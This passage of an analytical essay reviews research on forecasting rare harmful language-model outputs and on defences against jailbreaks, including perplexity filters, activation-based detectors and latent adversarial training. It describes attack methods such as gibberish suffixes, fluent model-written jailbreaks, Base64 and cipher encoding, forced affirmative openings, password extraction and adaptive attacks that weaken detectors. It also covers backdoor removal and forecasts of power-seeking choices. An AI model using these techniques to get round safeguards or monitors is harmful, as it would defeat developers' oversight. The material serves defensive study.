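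A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling to find out how often responses contained a keyword from the correct instructions, which is closer to measuring real misuse. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often instructions from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is where a forecast is most useful. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

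A behaviour that is very unlikely on any single prompt can become likely across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the probability of seeing it at least once is 63 per cent. For the harmful sentences, forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### When the forecasts fail

Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than their test samples, and drew both from the same distribution. They didn't study changes in what users ask, or attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's responses.

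Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

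Such errors may occur because the line curves beyond the sample, or because the deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. To study the second cause, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts designed to extract the password. Optimised prompts made up 0.32 per cent of the collection, so a test sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No method of drawing the line can solve this problem if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

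The original forecasts may have done better because one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its risks are easier to forecast. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third and barely changed the model.

### Single responses and rates

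The frequency of a response over a fixed distribution of inputs can be easy to forecast even when the response to a single input is unpredictable. Cryptographic hashes are an extreme case. The first bit of a new text's hash is unpredictable, but it will be 1 for about half of all texts.

Language models show a milder version of this. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19 per cent for the most effective rewording. Choosing the most effective of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but the probabilities often changed by orders of magnitude.

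Yet when they used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, the predictions were accurate. The split was random, so nearly every request must have had rewordings in both groups. The result therefore shows that the risk from new wordings of familiar requests is predictable, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for new kinds of request.

A measured failure rate can still be informative if the distribution changes by a limited amount. If no prompt is more than K times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the rate in the test. For example, if the rate in the test is below three in a million and K is 100, the rate in deployment is below three in ten thousand.

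If an attacker always sends the same string, K is one divided by the probability that the test would have drawn that string. K is about 10²⁶ for a typical 20-token string of ordinary text, and usually far larger for gibberish. The limit on the failure rate is then far above 100 per cent, so it excludes no possible failure rate.

Attacks can have a predictable success rate too, if they come from a fixed source. A developer with a program that generates jailbreaks can test a sample of its output and forecast how many of the next million will work. That forecast no longer applies once the attacker uses the model's responses to choose the next prompt.

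## Filters and training that aim to cover unusual inputs

Because attackers adapt, developers also try to reject unusual inputs or train models to handle them. These defences also test the argument about missing data. If attacks worked only because their inputs were unusual, a filter that rejected unusual strings would stop them.

### Rejecting improbable text

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is under some language model and rejects it if its perplexity is above a threshold T. Such a filter can exclude nearly all possible strings. At most Tⁿ strings of n tokens can have a perplexity of T or less, since each such string has a probability of at least 1/Tⁿ. With a threshold of 1,000, a filter based on GPT-2 accepts at most 10⁶⁰ of the 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, or one in 10³⁴.

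Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on an attack that adds a suffix of 20 gibberish tokens, found by an automated search, to a harmful request. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96 per cent on Guanaco-7B, the two models used in the search. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filter caught essentially every attack on four models and 99 per cent of those on a fifth. A short suffix may barely change the perplexity of a long prompt, so they also checked each run of ten tokens separately, which caught all the attacks.

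Alon and Kamfonas also proposed in 2023 that perplexity could separate machine-generated suffixes from normal queries. *SafeAligner* (2024) uses their filter as a baseline and sets the threshold by the same rule as Jain and colleagues. This threshold accepts every plainly worded request in AdvBench. The filter is meant to catch strange text, so the model itself still has to refuse the harmful requests that get through.

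The main drawback of these filters is false alarms. When Jain and colleagues ran them on ordinary instructions, the simple version rejected 6.3 per cent on average and the ten-token version 8.9 per cent. The simple version's rate ranged from 2.7 to 11.1 per cent, depending on the model. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the simple filter would reject about 630 harmless prompts for every attack. Jain and colleagues consider rejection rates this high untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to further defences instead of rejecting them. For example, another model could paraphrase a flagged prompt. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning of an ordinary request but remove the exact tokens that a gibberish suffix depends on.

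False alarms are common because small errors can make short texts very improbable. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject the misspelled review even though it is harmless.

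### Fluent jailbreaks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a perplexity filter on emails with hidden instructions, which an assistant might retrieve while working for a user. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that fluent attacks have become more important because many defences filter out prompts with high perplexity. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that the search methods of the time could rarely produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective. Many later attacks avoid this difficulty by having a language model write the prompts.

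*GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of jailbreak on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. TAP, an attack in which a language model writes the prompts, succeeded between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Gibberish suffixes succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on six of the models and 43 per cent of the time on the seventh.

The low figures don't show that gibberish suffixes have stopped working, because Mia and colleagues took their optimised prompts from a public repository, and suffixes made for one model often fail on others. Their version of Vicuna-7B resisted all the suffixes, but Jain and colleagues succeeded against an earlier version when they attacked it directly. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment shows that fluent text alone can make a model fail.

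An input therefore doesn't have to be improbable to cause failure, nor is improbability enough, since chat models usually respond to random tokens with a reply saying that they make no sense. The huge number of possible strings contributes much less to the danger than the argument implies, because a filter can reject all but one in 10³⁴ of them and still accept many of the most effective attacks.

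### Ordinary text that safety training missed

A fluent jailbreak may still be unlike the text used in post-training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) made this idea prominent under the name "mismatched generalization". *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using inputs that pre-training covered but safety training covered poorly. Its example is a harmful request in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

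Other languages and ciphers can have a similar effect. Requests hidden in ciphers succeeded 39 to 94 per cent of the time in the seven small models that Mia and colleagues tested. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A better test would add enciphered requests to a model's safety training and check whether the model then refused new enciphered requests without becoming more resistant to other attacks.

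The idea of mismatched generalisation differs from the claim that training determines behaviour only where there was data. A particular harmful request in Base64 has probably never appeared in any training text, yet the model can decode it because its ability to decode extends to new strings, while its tendency to refuse doesn't extend as far. The model's behaviour on these inputs may be quite predictable, since it treats them like any other encoded request. If its ability to decode didn't extend to the string either, the model couldn't understand the request or comply with it.

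The dangerous inputs of this type are therefore those that a model can understand but has not learned to refuse. They are a tiny part of the token space, and developers can search for them by language, code and format. A perplexity filter is a poor substitute for this search. If the filter's model has seen little Zulu, for example, the filter will probably reject harmless messages in Zulu.

A hundred languages, fifty codes or formats and two hundred kinds of scenario would still make a million combinations. A developer would need examples of all of them only if refusals did not carry over to new combinations, for example if a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests in Zulu and in Base64 still failed to refuse them in Zulu written in Base64.

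Wei and colleagues also attributed some jailbreaks to what they called competing objectives, a cause unrelated to missing data. Some prompts create a conflict between a model's training to refuse and its training to follow instructions, for example by telling it to begin its answer with an enthusiastic "Absolutely!". Both the request and the instruction may be well represented in the training data, so covering more unusual text would not necessarily help.

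### Detectors that use activations

Since perplexity can't identify fluent jailbreaks, some researchers look for signs of them inside the model. Mia and colleagues built a detector called GUARD-SLM that uses a single layer. It takes the activation at the last token of a prompt and rescales each entry to a standard range. A classifier then compares the result with activations from known harmless and harmful prompts. The comparison between two activations u and v uses

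K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²),

which is one if the activations are identical and approaches zero as they move apart. The constant γ controls how quickly it falls.

In Llama 2 7B, the detector caught essentially all the prompts in eight of the nine jailbreak categories, whichever of the model's 32 layers it used. It caught only 53 per cent of plain harmful requests when it used the first layer, but 99.5 per cent when it used layers in the second half of the network.

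The early layers have combined little information from different parts of the prompt, so the detector was probably recognising surface features there, such as the attacks' length or standard wording. Its data apparently included examples of all nine attack types, which would make those features easier to recognise. Harmful meaning seems to become detectable only in later layers, so an unusual form and a harmful request are separate properties even inside the model. Mia and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so a detector that flagged nearly every long prompt might have done as well on many of the jailbreaks.

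Zhang and colleagues' method, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), instead follows a prompt through all the layers. It learns from harmless and plainly harmful prompts but needs no examples of jailbreaks.

1. Run the model on 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, and record the last token's activation at every layer.
2. Do the same for a new prompt. At each layer, sort the 1,600 reference prompts by the distance between their activations and the new one.
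3. Find the ten nearest harmless prompts in the sorted list, and average their positions.
4. Collect these averages from all the layers into one list, and flag the prompt if its list is unusual compared with those of harmless prompts.

If the ten nearest reference prompts at some layer are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If thirty harmful prompts are nearer than any harmless one, the average position of the ten nearest harmless prompts is at least 35.5. The method decides whether a whole list is unusual with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and measures how quickly each list is separated from the others.

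Harmless prompts stayed close to other harmless prompts in every layer. Jailbreaks tended to be closer to harmful prompts in some layers and then move towards harmless ones in the deeper layers, sometimes going back and forth. Zhang and colleagues describe jailbreaks as pushing activations into a space that the model's safety checks do not monitor. Their measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that jailbreaks make the later layers represent a harmful request much like an ordinary one. The method can't distinguish these explanations well because it uses only the order of the reference prompts by distance, and a prompt far from all 1,600 of them would still have a nearest one.

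The table compares MTK with two detectors that use fewer layers. HSF classifies activations from the last layer, while HiddenDetect measures how closely activations in selected layers align with a direction associated with refusal. All the attacks in the table are gibberish suffixes.

| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught by HSF | Attacks caught by HiddenDetect | Attacks caught by MTK |
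|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 3% | 19% |
| 1% | 19% | 52% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 30% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% | 43% | 88% | 95% |

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is no better than that of many perplexity filters, and a busy service would need a much lower one. At 0.1 per cent, MTK misses four attacks in five. Even at that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the service would have about 50 false alarms for every attack it caught.

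Unlike perplexity filters, MTK also detects fluent jailbreaks. Its average score across ten kinds of attack was between 0.92 and 0.95 in each of four models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HSF averaged between 0.63 and 0.81. MTK did best when it used all the layers, and the deeper half of the network was consistently more useful than the shallower half.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. At a 95 per cent detection rate, MTK wrongly flagged 2 per cent of these questions, compared with 32 per cent for HSF. This probably overstates MTK's advantage, because 200 of its harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as these questions, although Zhang and colleagues say that their reference and test prompts come from different datasets. When the reference prompts came from other sources, MTK's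 average score in Llama 2 fell to 0.88.

Attackers who know how a detector works can weaken it. Such attacks reduced the detection rates of four earlier detectors to between 0 and 28 per cent. They reduced MTK's detection rate to 76 per cent in Llama 2 and 85 per cent in Vicuna, and Zhang and colleagues accept that future attacks may do better against it. Jain and colleagues cite a theoretical result that finding a strong detector should be as hard as building a robust model.

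The models still complied with many of the prompts that the detectors missed, so a prompt can look ordinary by one measure of activations and still cause harm. Other measures may reveal something unusual about it, as MTK often did, but calling the prompt "unusually represented" then describes only what one detector measured and does not explain in general why models fail.

### Training on inputs and on activations

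Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail, then trains the model to respond properly to them. The search finds only some of these inputs, and training on them may teach the model to recognise that type of attack without helping it against others.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation for text. An attack on an image classifier needs as few as one to five gradient calculations, so a developer can run a new attack on every training example. The suffix search that Jain and colleagues used took 513,000 model evaluations, so running it for each of 10,000 training examples would take about five billion. Jain and colleagues tried variants of adversarial training that need less computation and concluded that making it work for language models was still an open problem.

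Latent adversarial training avoids the search for strings by changing activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat a model as two parts. The part f computes the activations up to some layer, and the part g computes the output from them. Training then aims to find

min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i).

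Here θ denotes the weights of both parts, x_i is a training input, y_i is the desired output and L is the loss. The inner step finds a change δ_i, no longer than ε, that maximises the loss on that example. The outer step adjusts the weights to minimise the loss with that change applied. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds δ_i to the input x_i.

Activations can change in small steps, so gradient methods can find a harmful δ_i quickly. Each step of this inner search takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the method needs several times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, but far less than a token search for each example. Casper and colleagues also hoped that harmful changes to activations would resemble the effects of inputs nobody had thought to test. To keep the changes realistic, they kept every entry of an activation within the range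 seen in the current batch of examples.

Latent adversarial training had its strongest results in image classification. The tests used 18 kinds of attack that the network had not seen in training, and measured the trade-off between accuracy on attacked images and accuracy on normal ones. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training often made the network more vulnerable to the new attacks, so covering one set of unusual inputs can reduce protection against others.

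The gains for text were smaller. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the trade-offs by only about 1 per cent more than the alternative. For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on a mixture of good and bad responses and added eight backdoors, each with its own trigger word. They then trained it on good responses alone while perturbing its activations, to see whether it would unlearn the bad responses and the backdoors.

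Latent training was better at removing the bad responses on one dataset, but the methods differed little on the other. It was also better at removing the backdoors on one dataset and worse on the other, although the backdoors were the same. With some settings, both methods made a backdoor harder to remove.

The text comparison was also narrower than its name suggests. The "ordinary" version changed the embeddings instead of searching for token strings, so it compared changes at the input with changes a few layers later. The experiments don't show that either method beats training on real attacks. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they found the latent method sensitive to the choice of layer and hard to tune.

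Later tests by other researchers better show what such training can do against harmful requests. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, a model with latent adversarial training withstood forced first words but not steering. Suresh and colleagues' related method, applied to Llama's features, sharply reduced the model's compliance with new jailbreaks from the same collection. These results show that a model can learn to refuse many prompts that were not in its training data, but they don't show protection against every string.

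### How much training would have to cover

Training cannot include every dangerous string, but latent adversarial training might protect a model against some of those it leaves out, because the later layers of a model depend on a prompt only through the activations at the layer before them. Suppose that training succeeded completely, so that no change of length ε or less to those activations could make the model fail on any training example. The model would then be safe on every string whose activations came within ε of those for a training example with the same desired response, even if nobody had ever seen the string.

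Real training falls short of this, since the inner search finds only some of the harmful changes. Even if it found them all, training would still need enough examples to cover all the activations that matter. In d dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2^d, so covering a ball with others of half its radius takes at least 2^d of them. Activations for ordinary text seem to vary in about 20 dimensions, at least in small models, which would make the minimum about a million. If activations for strange text varied in all 4,096 dimensions, the minimum would be about 10¹²³³. Training on all 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens would take fewer examples.

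Even 20 dimensions may be too many, because the later layers use the activations at every position in the prompt. If a 20-token prompt could vary independently in 20 dimensions at each position, the minimum would be 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. Counting internal states instead of strings therefore does not reduce the number unless those states are closely related to one another.

In many chat models, refusal depends heavily on a few directions. Training that strengthens the link between harmful requests and those directions can therefore affect many states at once, so a model doesn't have to learn each state separately. This would explain how Suresh and colleagues reduced compliance with new jailbreaks by training on only a few thousand others. The amount of training needed would then depend mainly on the number of kinds of input to which refusal does not extend by itself.

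Nobody knows how large that number is. Suresh and colleagues tested new prompts from the same collection they had trained on, and Casper and colleagues found that training an image network on some attacks made it more vulnerable to others. A more informative experiment would be to train a model to refuse in some languages, codes and scenarios, then measure how often it refuses in the ones left out and in new combinations of the ones used in training.
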